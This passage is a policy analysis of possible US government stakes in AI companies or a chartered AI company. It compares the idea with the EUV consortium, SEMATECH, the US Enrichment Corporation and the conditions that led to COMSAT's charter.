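It is unclear how the government could legally take stakes in AI companies. It got its stake in Intel largely by turning CHIPS Act grants into shares, and frontier developers have no comparable grants to convert. Stan wrote in June that no legal mechanism existed for such stakes. A gift would be simpler than a purchase, and a 5% holding would not violate the Government Corporation Control Act because it would not give an agency control of the company. But someone would still need authority to hold the shares, vote them and spend the income.

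### Three earlier ventures

Companies and the government have shared the work on an important technology several times since COMSAT. Three of these ventures are especially similar to the Genesis Mission. One used the national laboratories, another brought rivals together with federal money, and the third ran the uranium plants at Paducah and Portsmouth, where developers now plan to build data centers.

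| | Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) consortium | SEMATECH | US Enrichment Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | A private company that Intel, AMD and Motorola set up in 1997, with a CRADA at three laboratories | A nonprofit that 14 American chip firms set up in 1987 | A federal corporation from 1993; fully private from 1998 |
| Money | About $250 million from chipmakers | About $100 million a year from the Defense Department until 1996, with members matching it | Sale brought the government about $1.9 billion |
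| Result | A working prototype in 2001 | Better American chipmaking equipment; overall effect disputed | Bought and resold uranium from Russian warheads; failed to replace its old plants |
| End | Research agreement finished; the Dutch firm ASML commercialized the technology | Gave up federal funds, then became part of a New York state university in 2015 | Bankruptcy in 2014; survives as Centrus Energy |

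#### Chipmakers at the laboratories

Chipmakers print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths can print smaller features. In the 1990s Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia had unusual skill with extreme-ultraviolet light, partly from weapons and fusion research. When federal support for the work ran short, Intel organized a company with other chipmakers to pay for it. Micron, Infineon and IBM joined later.

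This is the best precedent for a joint AI company that needs no charter. The firms founded it themselves, so the Government Corporation Control Act was not a problem, and a CRADA was enough to govern the research. The firms also paid the laboratories in cash, whereas Genesis partners mostly give credits.

The chipmakers cooperated easily because they all wanted to buy the machine and none planned to sell it. AI developers who pooled their training methods, by contrast, would be sharing what they sell.

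The government let ASML take part in return for promises about work in the United States, and ASML bought the main American competitor, Silicon Valley Group, in 2001. Chips made with the new machines did not reach the market in quantity until about 2019, and ASML is still the only company that makes the machines. American chip designers benefited greatly, but the country lost the equipment industry it had hoped to keep. A charter could have limited foreign ownership, as COMSAT's did, but an American toolmaker might not have had the money and patience to spend nearly two decades on the problem.

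#### Rivals with matching funds

Chip firms founded SEMATECH because Japanese competitors were overtaking them. Congress approved its federal funding through the defense budget without writing a charter, and the consortium registered under the 1984 research act for antitrust protection. Each member paid about 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million a year, and lent staff.

The members first meant to develop manufacturing methods together in a shared factory, but they soon found that they did not want to show each other their best methods. They turned instead to helping their shared equipment suppliers. An AI consortium would probably make a similar choice and work on chip security, testing and data standards rather than jointly train a leading model. The Genesis Mission's four working groups already work on similar topics.

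American firms regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s. SEMATECH's supporters gave it much of the credit, but American strength in microprocessors and new Korean competition for Japan's memory chips also mattered. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that its members had cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, presumably because they no longer duplicated each other's work. That was efficient if the projects they dropped were redundant. In AI safety, though, two teams that test the same model separately may find different faults, so a joint body that saved money by cutting duplicate tests could make the testing worse.

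In 1994, SEMATECH's board made the rare decision to stop taking federal money after 1996. The consortium later admitted foreign members.

#### A chartered company that failed

The US Enrichment Corporation is the only one of the three that Congress created. It took over the Energy Department's business of enriching uranium for power plants, and the government sold all its shares to private investors in 1998.

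Congress left the company with a conflict between profit and public duty. The company was the government's sole agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, under a program meant to keep the material away from terrorists and hostile states. Every shipment from Russia replaced uranium that the company could have produced itself. Joseph Stiglitz, President Clinton's chief economic adviser, had warned that a private owner would have reason to buy less from Russia than national security required. Deliveries continued until 2013, but with repeated disputes over price and requests for federal help.

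The plants were also old and used huge amounts of electricity, while European competitors had efficient centrifuges. The company stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth in 2001 and at Paducah in 2013. It could not finance a centrifuge plant of its own, and the government kept the contaminated sites.

The warning applies to any costly duty in an AI company's charter. Suppose Congress required a chartered company to hold back a profitable model for three months of safety tests. The shareholders would lose three months of sales, and the managers would have an incentive to declare the tests finished early. Directors appointed by the president would be a weak safeguard on their own. Congress could also compensate the company for the delay, let a regulator decide when the tests are finished, or impose the same delay on competitors.

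### COMSAT's conditions compared with AI's

A charter is easier to pass when certain conditions are present. Five seem relevant, although COMSAT itself did not meet all of them.

| Condition | Satellites in 1962 | AI in December 2026 | Event that could change it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government controls an essential input | Yes, rocket launches | No for chips; partly for exports, releases and land | Officials ration chips in an emergency |
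| Everyone needs one shared network | Largely | No | One training run becomes too expensive for any single firm |
| Private capital is scarce | No | No | Investors lose confidence in AI |
| One incumbent dominates | Yes, AT&T | Nvidia in chips; nobody in models | One developer pulls far ahead |
| Congress agrees | On the goal, but not on ownership | On AI for science, but not on ownership | A specific deal or a crisis forces a vote |

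#### Control of an essential input

The government could offer COMSAT something no private firm could sell. In AI, it can mostly just restrict exports or delay a release. This can push a developer toward an agreement, but it doesn't give a new company anything to build with. That could change quickly if a war or blockade cut off chips from Taiwan. If officials had to decide which American companies got the remaining chips, they could supply a chartered company first.

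#### One shared network

Forethought points out that a satellite system was more useful when everyone joined it, and that other countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them. AI models do not depend on a shared system in this way, and a laboratory can use several competing models at once. The closest equivalent to a shared network is the Genesis platform. A chartered company could run it, but the laboratories already do.

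Cost could give developers a different reason to share. If a single training run cost $1 trillion, which MacAskill thinks is possible, two or three developers might prefer a joint run to no run at all, especially if they could still build separate products on the result.

#### Scarce capital

The government chartered COMSAT even though private investors were eager to fund it, so plentiful private money for AI does not rule out a charter. That money mainly affects the terms, because rich companies can refuse a bad offer.

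A crash would give the government more bargaining power. If OpenAI could not pay for its data centers, for example, Nvidia's guarantees would cover part of the loss, but OpenAI might still need a rescuer. The Treasury could then demand shares and board seats, as governments have done with failing banks. A rescue would be a poor way to design a lasting institution, because officials would have only days to settle questions that Congress should debate for months.

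#### A dominant incumbent

Fear of an AT&T monopoly helped unite people who otherwise disagreed about satellites. No model developer is comparably dominant, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep overtaking one another. Nvidia is the closest equivalent, but a chartered company would probably become another large customer for its chips and do little to weaken it.

This condition could change faster than the others. If one developer automated its own research and left its competitors a year behind, as in *AI 2027*, Congress might charter a public competitor or demand a stake in the leader. But Congress might act too late, because the leader would by then have less need for anything the government could offer.

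#### Agreement in Congress

Congress was divided in 1962, as the filibuster showed, but Kennedy had given it a specific proposal. Today's lawmakers like the Genesis Mission. In an April 2026 letter released by the Office of Rep. Wittman, a group of them wrote that it "goes well beyond the Manhattan Project and Apollo missions". AIP reported that Representative Deborah Ross, a senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was also enthusiastic, although she attacked the administration's cuts to the Energy Department. But Congress has so far provided little money. IFP counts $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work in the 2025 budget law and $115 million for the NNSA.

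Trump and Sanders both want the public to have a stake in AI companies, but they disagree about whether that stake should bring control. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, called them an "unusual duo", and most Republicans and Democrats have yet to support the idea.

The OpenAI talks could do more to bring about a vote than another general proposal would. If the company gave the government 5% of its shares, Congress would have to consider who should hold them, how to vote them and whether other developers should give the same. A charter would have to answer these questions, among others, and lawmakers would be debating them with $42.5 billion at stake.
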